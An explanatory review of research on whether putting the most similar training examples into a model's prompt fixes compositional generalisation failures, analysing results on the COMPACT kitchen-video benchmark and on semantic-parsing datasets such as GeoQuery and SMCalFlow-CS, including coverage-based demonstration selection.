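# Does showing a model the most similar examples fix its failures on new combinations?

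## What is a compositional failure, and what would count as fixing it?

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, give the example of someone who understands "green plate", "black plate" and "green vase", and so understands "black vase" the first time they encounter it. Language models, and multimodal models that also take in images, video or sound, are less dependable. They can show a compositional failure, which means they do well on test items drawn at random from the same data as their training examples but lose much of that accuracy when the test recombines parts that the examples kept apart.

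One proposed remedy leaves the model unchanged. For each test item, a program finds the most similar training examples and puts them in the prompt with their answers. This usually raises accuracy on new combinations, often by a wide margin, but it does not reliably narrow the gap with accuracy on familiar combinations, and the evidence does not show that it closes the gap. In *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022) used OpenAI's code-writing model Codex and concluded that similar examples are not enough, because often no training example is similar enough to the new item. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, so the scores are a poor guide to today's systems, though the pattern may carry over better.

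### Familiar parts, new combinations

The basic parts are called atoms, and their combinations are called compounds. In a description of a kitchen video, "cut" and "celery" are atoms and "cut celery" is a compound. To test whether a model can handle new compounds, researchers compare two ways of splitting a dataset. A random split assigns examples to the training and test sets by chance, so both sets contain the same kinds of compound. In a compositional split, the atoms in the test set also appear in the training set, but the test set includes compounds that are absent or rare in training.

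The first of the standard tests was SCAN, introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017). It pairs 20,910 navigation commands, such as "jump twice", with the sequences of actions that carry them out. Recurrent networks were then the dominant models in machine translation, and the best one got 99.8% of the test commands right on a random split. When the training set contained "jump" only as a bare command, while other verbs appeared in every combination, the best network got 1.2% of the "jump" combinations right. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced CFQ, which has 239,357 questions, many of them about films, each paired with a formal query that looks up the answer in the Freebase database. Three network designs scored 97% to 99% on a random split and 15% to 19% on splits that made the combinations as new as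 possible. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) paired English sentences with logical formulas and withheld chosen pairings of word and grammatical role from training. "Hedgehog", for instance, occurs in training only as a subject and in the test as an object. Networks scored 96% to 99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16% to 35% across 21 kinds of generalisation. All three datasets test semantic parsing, the translation of a sentence into a formal program or query, and all these early networks were trained only on the benchmark, with no pretraining on other text. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) later reported near-perfect results from standard networks on SCAN's "jump" test after changing the mix of training examples. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi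 and Potts) pointed out that models generally succeed on one COGS task while no model then available made headway on another.

Items in a random test set are usually new as well. For example, one test command in SCAN's random split was "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". The full command was not in the training set, but each of its two halves appeared there 83 times. Compositional splits remove this kind of support to varying degrees, so some test combinations are newer than others. When Lake and Baroni ran the same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump", the best network scored 90.3%. They explain that the action for a left turn also occurs inside many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it in use. Accuracy on "jump" also improved when the training set included some of its combinations. With eight of them, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%,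 and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

A test item can also be new in more than one way. In *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*, Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024) distinguish systematicity, which is recombining known parts ("red" and "car" into "red car"), from productivity, which is handling sequences longer than any in training. Benchmarks often group both under compositional generalisation, but a model could plausibly improve at one and not the other.

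Keysers and colleagues put a number on how far a split separates the compounds. Their rule is to keep the frequencies of atoms as similar as possible in the two sets and to make the frequencies of compounds as different as possible. The outcome is a maximum compound divergence split. Both halves of the rule use one formula:

D = 1 − C, where C = Σ p^a × q^(1−a)

The sum runs over the items, either all the atoms or all the compounds. For each item, p is its share of the training set and q its share of the test set. If the two distributions match exactly, C is 1 and the divergence D is 0. If they share no items, C is 0 and D is 1. The exponent a is 0.5 for atoms, which weights the two sets equally, and 0.1 for compounds.

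Suppose the training set is "cut onion, wash celery" and the test set is "cut celery, wash onion". Each of the four words (atoms) makes up a quarter of both sets, so each contributes 0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5 = 0.25. These contributions add up to 1, so atom divergence is 0. Each phrase (compound) makes up half of one set and none of the other, so every product is 0, C is 0, and compound divergence is 1. Every word is equally common in training and test, but none of the test phrases appear in training.

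With an exponent of 0.1, compound divergence falls sharply when even a few test compounds appear in training. Suppose the test set stays the same, but the training set has 100 phrases, with 49 of "cut onion", 49 of "wash celery", and one each of "cut celery" and "wash onion". The atoms still match exactly. Each of the two shared compounds contributes 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or about 0.34, so C is about 0.68 and compound divergence falls from 1 to about 0.32. With an exponent of 0.5, it would fall only to about 0.86. Keysers and colleagues chose the lower exponent because they cared more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about whether its frequency matches.

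In CFQ, the atoms are the rules that generate a question, and the compounds are structures that several rules build together, weighted to limit double counting of structures nested inside larger ones. A search procedure adds examples to the two sets one at a time, keeping both divergences close to their targets. With atom divergence held to 0.02 or less, compound divergence on CFQ reached about 0.7, so some overlap in compounds remained. Compound divergence does seem to track difficulty. For the three model designs that Keysers and colleagues trained, it accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy across splits, against 11% to 22% for differences in length. In *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Yagcioglu, İnce and colleagues (2024) later used the same formula to divide COMPACT, their dataset of kitchen videos.

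### Similar examples in the prompt

In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Each input-output example is called a demonstration, and demonstrations are chosen from a demonstration pool, usually the training set. The prompt lists some demonstrations and ends with the test input. The model then generates an answer piece by piece, and the probability of each piece depends on the demonstrations, the test input and the answer so far.

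The choice of demonstrations can affect accuracy a good deal. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 five random sets of demonstrations for judging whether film reviews were positive, and accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. They proposed replacing random selection with similarity retrieval, which scores every example in the pool independently against the test input and puts the highest scorers in the prompt.

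There are two common ways to compute the score. One is BM25, a formula from search engines that scores each example by the words it shares with the test input. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. The formula also lowers the scores of long examples, because they contain more words that could match by accident. Plain BM25 matches "chop the carrot" with "slice the carrot" only on "the" and "carrot", and doesn't count the similarity in meaning between "chop" and "slice".

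Embedding similarity can do better there. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with related meanings tend to lie close together. Liu and colleagues first encode every input in the pool, then the test input. They measure how close the test input is to each of the others, using either the straight-line distance between the two embeddings or the cosine of the angle between them. They then place the k nearest examples, with their answers, before the test input. On 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten nearest examples as demonstrations and 31% with the ten farthest. This is good evidence that closeness helps, though the comparison is with the worst available examples rather than random ones. The experiment also did not test new combinations.

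Close matches are harder to find for new combinations. For "cut celery", a pool from a random split will probably contain "cut celery" itself, or something very near it. A pool from the toy split above contains "cut onion" and "wash celery", which each match only half of the request. Levy and colleagues give the example "Book a meeting with Jake's supervisor", where the pool may contain "Book a meeting with Jake" and "Who is Jake's supervisor?" but nothing that combines the two. Since retrieval scores each example separately, it may also fill the prompt with near-duplicates that match one half and leave out the other. So there is reason to expect similar demonstrations to help most where the model already has least trouble. If that happens, accuracy improves on both kinds of split, but the gap between them grows.

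"New" in these experiments means new relative to the pool. A pretrained model has surely seen "cut celery" somewhere in its training text. Yagcioglu and colleagues acknowledge this kind of exposure in the pretrained models they tested. It can inflate scores. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports a drastic drop for pretrained models, and none for the others, when unfamiliar strings replace the test words. A good score on a compositional split is therefore weaker evidence of recombination for a pretrained model than it was for the small networks of 2017. A bad score is harder to explain away, because the model failed despite whatever help its pretraining gave.

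### What would count as a fix

Semantic parsing is usually scored by exact match, the share of outputs identical to the reference answer. The absolute gap is accuracy in distribution (on familiar kinds of combination) minus accuracy on new combinations, in percentage points. The relative gap, which Hosseini and colleagues use, divides that difference by accuracy in distribution to give the proportion of that accuracy lost on new combinations.

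The two can disagree. Here are some invented scores for one model with random and then with similar demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Familiar combinations | New combinations | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 50% |
| Similar | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 37.5% |

Similar demonstrations have widened the absolute gap by half but narrowed the relative gap by a quarter. The gap also widens when measured by errors instead of successes: new combinations produce 1.3 times as many errors as familiar ones with random demonstrations, and 2.5 times as many with similar ones. All these figures are correct, so readers can best avoid being misled by looking at the two accuracies themselves.

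Each measure is also unreliable at low scores. A model that gets 2% of familiar items right cannot have an absolute gap of more than two points, so it can look consistent even though it cannot do the task. If the same model gets 1% of new combinations right, its relative gap is 50%, even though the one-point difference could easily be chance. In 2022, every model that Hosseini and colleagues tried except Codex scored almost zero on CFQ and SCAN, so they left the others out of their analysis of those two datasets.

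The size of a compositional failure also depends on what the new combinations are compared with. Levy and colleagues use separate test sets for familiar and new combinations. In one of their datasets, SMCalFlow-CS, the familiar requests concern either calendar events or an organisation's staff structure, and the new combinations involve both. Those requests may be harder for reasons besides novelty. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same test questions in both conditions. They take questions from both halves of a compositional split and have the model answer each one twice, once with demonstrations from the question's own half and once with demonstrations from the other. Any difference between the two averages then comes from the demonstrations. However, this comparison no longer resembles ordinary use, where examples from the test half are not available.

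"Fixing" compositional failures with similar demonstrations could mean raising accuracy on new combinations, narrowing the gap, or closing it. In the invented case, accuracy on new combinations rises from 20% to 50%, but the gap narrows only on the relative measure and does not close on any measure.

Higher accuracy with similar demonstrations is weak evidence that a model has become better at composition, though it may be all that matters to someone who needs a working system. Levy and colleagues note that a model unfamiliar with the output language needs demonstrations just to learn which symbols exist. Similar demonstrations are more likely than random ones to contain the right symbols, so they can raise scores on every kind of test item without improving composition.

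A narrower gap between accuracy on familiar and new combinations is closer to what the word "fix" suggests, but the gap can also narrow because the model gets worse on familiar ones. If accuracy on familiar combinations fell from 80% to 60% while accuracy on new ones stayed at 50%, the gap would shrink from 30 points to 10 without any improvement on new combinations. A narrower gap counts as progress only if accuracy rises on new combinations and doesn't fall on familiar ones.

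Many of these experiments had too little data to show that a gap has disappeared. Levy and colleagues tested Codex on 100 examples for each split, because OpenAI limited how fast they could query it, and averaged over three runs. At an accuracy near 80%, a single sample of 100 has a standard error of about four points. Two samples of that size can easily differ by five points when the true accuracies are equal, and can just as easily show no difference when the true gap is five points.

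## What happened when models were shown the most similar kitchen scenes?

For each test scene in a set of kitchen videos, Yagcioglu and colleagues put the most similar training scenes in the prompt and asked two pretrained models what the cook would do next. Both models got less than half as many answers right on the compositional split as on a random one. The researchers concluded that the picture "does not change even when most similar examples are used". A large gap does remain, but we can't tell whether similar demonstrations widened or narrowed it, because the paper reports scores with random demonstrations for only one of the two splits.

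### The kitchen task

Yagcioglu and colleagues built their dataset, COMPACT, from EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a collection of 100 hours of first-person video from 45 home kitchens. Each clip has its natural sound and a short written narration, such as "wash the plate". They divided the collection into 22,136 sequences of four clips. A model gets the first three clips and has to write the narration of the fourth, a task they call next-utterance prediction. In an example on their project page, a cook opens a container, stirs pasta and picks up pasta, and the correct answer is "pour pasta".

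The dataset excludes sequences in which a narration continues the previous action, and keeps only those whose final noun appears in the first three narrations, so a model never has to guess an unmentioned object. It has 8,766 sequences: 4,407 for training, 2,184 for validation and 2,175 for testing. The compositional split has an atom divergence below 0.02 and a compound divergence above 0.6. For example, the training set contains "cut" and "pepper" but not "cut pepper".

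The split may be less strict than described. Yagcioglu and colleagues say the test answers are pairs that never occur in training, but a compound divergence of 0.6 is well below the maximum of 1. If the final value was close to 0.6, at least 36% of the compounds in the held-out data, counted by occurrence, must also occur in training. (Shared compounds that make up a fraction S of the held-out data can add at most S^0.9 to the sum C in the divergence formula, and C would be 0.4.) Their description is consistent with this overlap if the repeated compounds are all in the first three narrations. If some are in the answers, the test includes familiar pairs, and the gap on new pairs is probably larger than reported.

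The main comparison covers ten models. Eight are small networks that Yagcioglu and colleagues trained on the task. One of these had only the text of the narrations, and the others also had images, sound or the names of detected objects. The most accurate used features from ImageBind, a Meta model that places images, sound and text in one embedding space, and a trained decoder to turn them into a narration. The other two models were not trained on the task and relied on the prompt. IDEFICS 9B, an open model from Hugging Face, takes images and text. The 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA2-Chat, from Meta, takes only text. Both came out in 2023 and are far behind current models.

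Each prompt for these two models contained an instruction, five demonstrations and the three narrations of the test item. IDEFICS also got one image per narration. Yagcioglu and colleagues chose the demonstrations by counting the verbs and nouns each training example shared with the test item and taking the examples with the highest combined count. In a sample prompt, the test narrations are "pick up tins", "put down tins" and "move bowl". The first demonstration is "put down bowl", "move frying pan", "pick up spatula", with the answer "put down spatula". It shares three verbs and one noun with the test item, for a total of four. None of the five demonstrations mentions tins.

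The score doesn't depend on which verb goes with which noun, so a scene with "cut onion" and "wash celery" is a perfect match for one with "cut celery" and "wash onion". It doesn't depend on the images either. Yagcioglu and colleagues don't specify whether the count includes the test item's own fourth narration. If it does, the method is closer to oracle selection, because it uses the answer to choose the demonstrations, and the scores are higher than a real user could expect.

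### Accuracy on new and familiar pairs

To measure the gap, Yagcioglu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a random split of EPIC-KITCHENS-100. These are the exact-match scores for the two prompted models and two of the trained networks, with the gaps calculated from them:

| Model | Compositional split | Random split | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS, five demonstrations | 5.76% | 17.43% | 11.7 points | 67% |
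| LLaMA2, five demonstrations | 5.36% | 12.10% | 6.7 points | 56% |
| ImageBind features, trained decoder | 9.45% | 22.62% | 13.2 points | 58% |
| Text-only trained network | 2.89% | 8.95% | 6.1 points | 68% |

With 2,175 test items, a score near 6% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Chance could easily account for the difference between IDEFICS and LLaMA2 on the compositional split, but not for the drop between splits.

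The eight trained networks used no retrieval, and their relative gaps run from 58% to 68%. IDEFICS's gap is within that range and LLaMA2's is just below it, so there is little sign that similar demonstrations made the prompted models more consistent than ordinary training made the small networks. On both splits, IDEFICS was also less accurate than all seven trained networks that received more than text, while LLaMA2 was more accurate than the text-only network. Yagcioglu and colleagues also tried two other open multimodal models, OpenFlamingo 9B and Otter, but these got less than 1% of the answers right with five demonstrations, so they had hardly any accuracy to lose.

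The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. Yagcioglu and colleagues report four, and the relative gaps come out as follows:

| Model | Exact match | Category match | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS | 67% | 59% | 27% | 3% |
| LLaMA2 | 56% | 47% | 9% | 1% |
| ImageBind features, trained decoder | 58% | 44% | 18% | 2% |

The paper's version of BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is the share of individual words in the output that also occur in the reference answer, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. If the answer is "put down bowl" and the model writes "put down spatula", the exact-match score is zero and the BLEU score is two thirds. Because the right noun is always somewhere in the first three narrations, a model can also get partial credit by reusing words from the input. Much of this credit is available on both splits, so it shrinks the relative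 gap even if the model gets no better at combining verbs with nouns.

BERTScore compares the embeddings of the words in the output and the answer, and even poor outputs score high. IDEFICS scored 75.6 out of 100 with no demonstrations, although it got only 0.06% of the test answers exactly right, and 80.9 with five demonstrations. A gap of two or three points is therefore a large part of the range these models covered.

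Exact match has the opposite fault, since it marks "take plate" wrong when the answer is "pick up plate". Category match is probably the fairest of the four measures. It requires the right kind of verb and noun but not the exact words, so "slice paneer" counts as correct when the answer is "dice parmesan". The relative gaps on this measure are still between 44% and 59%.

### Did similarity help?

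Yagcioglu and colleagues compared similar demonstrations with random ones in a single experiment. It used IDEFICS on the validation set of the compositional split, and the scores are BLEU:

| Demonstrations | None | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.5 | 31.0 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| Similar | 28.5 | 34.8 | 23.4 | 23.5 |

Similar demonstrations beat random ones by about four or five points each time, an ordinary gain for a multimodal model. *What Factors Affect Multi-Modal In-Context Learning?* (2024) reports that retrieved demonstrations beat random ones by 3.84% on average, against more than 10% in text-only tasks, though its figures combine several measures. The gain is also not much larger than the effect of layout. In another test, Yagcioglu and colleagues changed only the arrangement of images and narrations in the prompt, and the BLEU score of IDEFICS moved by about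 3.5 points.

The direction of this result is believable, but the scores are odd. With no demonstrations, IDEFICS scored 28.5 here and 8.98 in the main test results. With one similar demonstration, it scored 34.8 here and 20.25 in the main results. The 34.8 is also higher than the best trained network's score on the same validation set (34.1). With five demonstrations, the two experiments roughly agree. This experiment was run only once, so we can't tell how much the score with random demonstrations would vary with another draw.

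The trends in the two experiments also conflict. In the main test results, BLEU rises steadily from no demonstrations to eight. In the selection experiment, it rises with the first demonstration and then drops so far that five similar demonstrations do worse than none. The model always took the most probable next word in the selection experiment, while it sampled from the likely words in the main one, which may explain some of the difference. But it is hard to see how this could triple the score with no demonstrations and slightly lower it with five, so something else in the setup probably differed.

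The comparison also uses only BLEU. Demonstrations chosen for their shared verbs and nouns show the model the right words, and those words raise BLEU even when the model pairs them wrongly. These figures therefore don't show whether similar demonstrations led to more correct pairs. The main results suggest that much of what IDEFICS learns from demonstrations is the style of the answer. Its exact match on the test set rises from 0.06% with no demonstrations to 4.12% with one, then only to 5.76% with five and 6.06% with eight. A single example is enough to show that the answer should be a short phrase like "put down bowl".

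The bigger difficulty is that one score is missing. Measuring how similarity affects the gap between the splits requires scores for random and similar demonstrations on both splits. Yagcioglu and colleagues have only three of these four scores, and one of the three comes from the odd selection experiment. On the compositional split, five similar demonstrations scored about 4 BLEU points higher than five random ones. Similarity narrowed the absolute gap if the gain on the random split was 2 points, but widened it if the gain was 10. The conclusion that similar examples leave the picture unchanged is fair if it means that a gap remains, but these scores can't show how the gap changed. Some experiments on text-to-program tasks do include all four scores.

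### A different pool for each split

There is some reason to think the missing score would show a wider gap, because of what retrieval can find. Training a network on each split produces two different networks, but IDEFICS and LLaMA2 had the same weights in both tests, so their accuracy can only have dropped because the test items or the demonstrations were different.

The demonstrations were bound to differ between the two splits. With a random split, the prompt for a scene where the cook is about to pour pasta can include another scene that ends in "pour pasta", so the model can copy the answer. If the split holds out that pair, the model has to combine "pour" and "pasta" itself. A model that was equally good at composing on both splits would still score higher on the random one.

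The same model does seem to benefit from having answers in its demonstrations. In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) tested IDEFICS 9B on captioning, image classification and questions about images, using demonstrations whose images and text were closest to the test item. Performance fell significantly when they kept the similar images but replaced the answers with random ones. For classification, they also took a vote among the retrieved answers, weighted by similarity, without using IDEFICS. The vote did about as well as IDEFICS did with the same demonstrations.

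For open-ended answers, a vote was not good enough, but the content of the retrieved answers still mattered. When Bertini Baldassini and colleagues used oracle selection, picking demonstrations whose answers were closest to the correct one, IDEFICS did much better than with ordinary retrieval. They conclude that retrieving similar examples helps partly because their answers resemble the correct one. None of their datasets held back combinations, so this is indirect evidence about COMPACT. If the same holds for IDEFICS on kitchen scenes, similar demonstrations should help it most when the pool contains the target pair.

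Two things weaken the argument. First, the ranking in COMPACT ignores which verb goes with which noun, so it may often miss the target pair even when the pool contains it. Yagcioglu and colleagues don't report how often the pair appeared in the prompt. Second, the compositional pool may contain some of the target pairs, if the overlap in compounds extends to the answers. An easy, direct test would be to delete every scene that ends in the target pair from the random pool, choose the demonstrations again, and see how much of the 17.43% remains.

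The test items also differ, which could account for part of the drop. The paper doesn't give the size of the random split or specify whether its sequences went through the same noun filter. A larger pool would offer closer matches regardless of the combinations. Using the same test questions in both conditions, as Hosseini and colleagues did, would remove this problem.

The pairs in the two test sets may also differ in how common they were in pretraining. Guo and Wray (*Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, 2026) found that this matters for videos from the same collection. They studied EgoVLPv2, a model that matches videos with captions, and counted how often each verb-noun pair occurred in its pretraining data. Of 9,668 test queries, 8,648 used pairs that occurred there and 713 used new pairs of familiar words. The model did better on the pairs from its pretraining data. Among those, the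 frequency of the pair predicted performance even after they controlled for how common the verb and the noun were separately. If one test set has more common pairs than the other, that difference could therefore produce a performance gap unrelated to the demonstrations.

Guo and Wray also found that familiarity can raise a model's score without improving composition. When they adjusted the matching scores according to how often each pair had occurred in pretraining, retrieval improved. But the adjustment barely changed how the model ranked the right caption against one with a swapped verb or noun ("wash onion" or "cut tomato" for "cut onion"). Their task, matching a caption to a visible action, is easier than predicting the next action and involves no demonstrations. Still, their result is a good reason not to treat the higher scores on COMPACT's random split as evidence of composition.

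### How predictable is the next action?

Even on the random split, the best model got only 22.62% of the narrations exactly right. This is partly because a scene can continue in several plausible ways. A cook who has just picked up some pasta might pour it, put it down or put it in a pan, but only one of these counts as correct. Yagcioglu and colleagues report no human score, so it isn't clear how much better anyone could do.

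They also trained networks to predict only the verb or only the noun. On the compositional split, the best of these got 45.4% of nouns right, while a rule that repeats the last noun mentioned got 57.2%. The rule works for the pasta example but fails when the cook puts down a chopping board and then picks up a pepper. It benefits from the filter that guarantees the right noun has already come up, but the networks had the same advantage and still scored lower. Many errors on COMPACT must therefore come from something more basic than a failure to combine familiar parts. The prompted models were not tested this way, so it is unknown whether IDEFICS or LLaMA2 would beat the rule.

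The rule gets only 2.4% of verbs right, because people rarely do the same thing twice in a row. The trained networks got 13% to 15% of verbs right on the compositional split and 20% to 22% on the random one, a relative gap of roughly a third. For nouns, the relative gap was 13% or less for every network except the one with ImageBind features, where it was 24%. New combinations probably make single verbs harder to predict because the networks had learned which verbs usually go with which nouns. If no one cuts a pepper in the training set, a network is less likely to predict "cut" for a scene with peppers.

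The next action is still hard to predict. *JFAA* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won that year's EPIC-KITCHENS-100 challenge, in which a model watches the video up to one second before an action starts and predicts what it will be. The system reached 27.95% mean top-5 recall, which is how often the right answer was among its five best guesses, calculated for each type of action and then averaged over the types. This figure isn't comparable with exact match on COMPACT, because rare actions count as much as common ones and the system has no narrations to read. But the standard test set it comes from was not designed to hold back combinations, so low scores on COMPACT's compositional split are partly due to the ordinary difficulty of the task.

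As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of COMPACT with a current model. Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) probably ran the closest test of a newer prompted model, in *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for the next action in EPIC-KITCHENS-100 videos, but they used the official split and mainly studied whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. A rerun is possible because the kitchen sequences have been public since April 2024, as *CompAct Dataset for Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. It would be most useful if it compared random and similar demonstrations on both splits and counted how often the prompt already contained the target pair.

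## In text-to-program tasks, do similar examples narrow the gap or only raise accuracy?

In semantic parsing, researchers have tested both random and similar demonstrations on familiar and new combinations, a comparison that is missing for the kitchen videos. Similar demonstrations raised accuracy on both kinds of combination, usually by a lot. On most splits, the absolute gap between familiar and new combinations grew while the relative gap shrank. Coverage selection, which picks a set of demonstrations that together contain the parts of the answer, raised accuracy further and usually narrowed the gap on both measures, though some gap nearly always remained. Most of this work dates from 2022 and 2023 and used Codex, which OpenAI has since retired.

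### Random, similar and covering demonstrations

Levy and colleagues gave Codex 24 demonstrations with each test request and varied how they chose them. For similar demonstrations, they ranked the pool by word overlap, using BM25. One of their datasets, GeoQuery, has 880 questions about US geography. An example is "What is the most populous state through which the mississippi runs?", and this is its program:

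`largest_one (population_1 (state (traverse_1 (riverid ("mississippi")))))`

The program works from the inside out. It takes the river named Mississippi, finds the states it crosses, and returns the most populous one.

GeoQuery has a random split and three kinds of compositional split. For the template split, researchers replace the names and numbers in each program with placeholders, then assign each template to either training or test. The second kind maximises compound divergence between training and test, and the third tests on longer programs than any in training. In SMCalFlow-CS, the new requests combine two domains, calendar events and staff structure. Its splits, 0-C, 8-C, 16-C and 32-C, are named after the number of combined examples in a pool of about 25,400.

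These are the exact-match scores. The last column is for Cover-LS, the main form of coverage selection that Levy and colleagues proposed:

| Test set | Random | Similar | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, random split | 53.7% | 86.3% | 88.7% |
| GeoQuery, template | 49.7% | 78.0% | 85.3% |
| GeoQuery, compound divergence | 42.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| GeoQuery, length | 30.7% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
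| SMCalFlow-CS, single domain | 43.0% | 81.7% | 86.0% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 0-C | 1.3% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 8-C | 0.3% | 34.0% | 53.3% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 16-C | 0.7% | 35.7% | 58.3% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 32-C | 2.0% | 50.3% | 73.5% |

The absolute gaps that follow from them, in points, with the relative gaps in brackets:

| Compositional split | Random | Similar | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 4.0 (7%) | 8.3 (10%) | 3.4 (4%) |
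| Compound divergence | 11.7 (22%) | 14.5 (17%) | 9.3 (10%) |
| Length | 23.0 (43%) | 22.0 (25%) | 16.0 (18%) |
| 0-C | 41.7 (97%) | 64.7 (79%) | 85.7 (100%) |
| 8-C | 42.7 (99%) | 47.7 (58%) | 32.7 (38%) |
| 16-C | 42.3 (98%) | 46.0 (56%) | 27.7 (32%) |
| 32-C | 41.0 (95%) | 31.4 (38%) | 12.5 (15%) |

Compared with random demonstrations, similar ones widened the absolute gap on five of the seven splits but narrowed the relative gap on six. The relative gaps on SMCalFlow-CS had little room to grow, because Codex got 2% or less of the combined requests right with random demonstrations. Some of the gap may also be due to differences in content between the two test sets.

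On 32-C, similar demonstrations narrowed both gaps. But the pool for that split contains 32 examples of the supposedly new combination, and retrieval can put some of them in the prompt. With similar demonstrations, accuracy rises from 17.0% when the pool has no examples of the combination to 50.3% when it has 32. Part of the narrowing therefore comes from giving the model examples of the combination it is tested on.

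Coverage selection is a more plausible fix. On every split except 0-C, it made both gaps smaller than similar demonstrations did, while also raising accuracy on familiar combinations.

With only 100 test items per split, the small gaps on GeoQuery are less certain than they look. The three runs mostly differ by only one or two points, less than fresh samples of 100 would produce. They probably reused the same items, in which case averaging them did not remove the sampling error. Levy and colleagues also ran the complete test sets once, without the random condition, and most of the GeoQuery gaps were larger:

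| Compositional split | Similar | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 14.2 (16%) | 9.8 (11%) |
| Compound divergence | 19.5 (22%) | 15.1 (17%) |
| Length | 23.1 (26%) | 21.4 (23%) |
| 8-C | 46.6 (59%) | 29.7 (36%) |
| 16-C | 41.6 (52%) | 21.3 (26%) |
| 32-C | 29.7 (37%) | 7.1 (9%) |

Coverage still beats similarity in every row, but its template gap is 9.8 points instead of 3.4. Each test set has hundreds of items, so chance is unlikely to explain the remaining gaps. Pool size may explain a little of the gap on GeoQuery, where the random split has 600 training examples and the compositional splits have about 440.

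On the third dataset, COVR-10, Codex scored 69.4% with random demonstrations and only 61.8% with similar ones. COVR-10 consists of artificial questions such as "What is the color of square dog?", and each of its ten test sets contains local structures missing from training. Levy and colleagues attribute the good result for random demonstrations to the synthetic language and its small vocabulary. Any 24 examples probably show most of the symbols, so choosing similar ones adds little and reduces variety. They report no random split for COVR-10, so the gap can't be calculated.

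### How coverage selection works

Cover-LS treats a program as a tree. Each function is linked to its arguments, and neighbouring arguments of the same function are linked to each other. A local structure is a connected piece of this tree. Levy and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "through which states does the longest river in texas run", which has this program once a placeholder replaces the name:

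`answer (state (traverse_1 (longest (river (loc_2 (stateid (string)))))))`

The selector doesn't have access to this program, so it relies on predictions. Levy and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, to write programs for the training questions. At test time, T5 writes one or more candidate programs, and Cover-LS collects the local structures from all of them. The correct parts of a candidate are useful even if the rest is wrong.

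Suppose T5 predicts the program correctly. The program has no branches, so every unbroken stretch of its eight symbols is a local structure. There are 36 of these, from single symbols to the whole chain. Cover-LS goes through them from largest to smallest. For each one, it picks the training example that contains the structure and is most similar to the question. If no example contains the structure, Cover-LS skips it.

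After each choice, Cover-LS crosses off all the structures that the new demonstration contains. It also removes every example with the same template from the pool, so choosing "which states does the missouri river run through" rules out the same question about the Colorado. If it reaches the end of the list before the prompt is full, it starts again with the remaining examples. The prompt orders the demonstrations from least to most similar.

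With room for four demonstrations, the two methods chose these:

| Similarity retrieval | Coverage selection |
|---|---|
| which states does the mississippi river run through | what state borders the least states excluding alaska and excluding hawaii |
| which states does the colorado river run through | what is the longest river in texas |
| which states does the missouri river run through | which states does the missouri river run through |
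| which states does the longest river run through | which states does the longest river run through |

The programs in three of the four similar demonstrations differ only in the river's name, and none of the four contains `loc_2`, the function that "in texas" requires. In the covering set, the question about Alaska and Hawaii helps little, but the program for "which states does the longest river run through" contains the start of the answer, from `answer` to `river`, and the program for "what is the longest river in texas" contains the rest, from `longest` to the end. Codex only had to join them where they overlap. It got the program right with the covering demonstrations and wrong with the similar ones.

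### When the guess is wrong

Cover-LS depends on T5's guesses, and T5 on its own got none of the 0-C test requests right. With Cover-LS, Codex scored 0.3% on this split, well below its 17.0% with similar demonstrations. The training set has no combined requests, so T5 had seen programs from only one domain at a time, and its guesses probably led Cover-LS to choose demonstrations from only one domain as well.

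Two methods that don't need a guess did much better on this split. Cover-Utt, which works like Cover-LS but covers the words of the request, scored 35.3%. The other method, which has no list of things to cover, scored 34.7%. It uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets of examples that are relevant to the request but unlike each other. Where T5's guesses were better, Cover-LS usually beat both methods.

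To see how much better selection could raise accuracy, Levy and colleagues also tried oracle selection, which looks for the structures in the correct program instead of guessed ones. On 0-C, Cover-LS rose from 0.3% to 40.7%, which confirms that the guesses were a large part of the problem, though Codex still got most of the requests wrong. On 8-C, it rose from 53.3% to 77.3%, seven points below the oracle score for single-domain requests.

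These scores aren't an upper limit. On the template split, oracle Cover-LS scored 81.2%, four points below the ordinary version. Levy and colleagues point out that knowing the correct program doesn't guarantee finding the best set of demonstrations.

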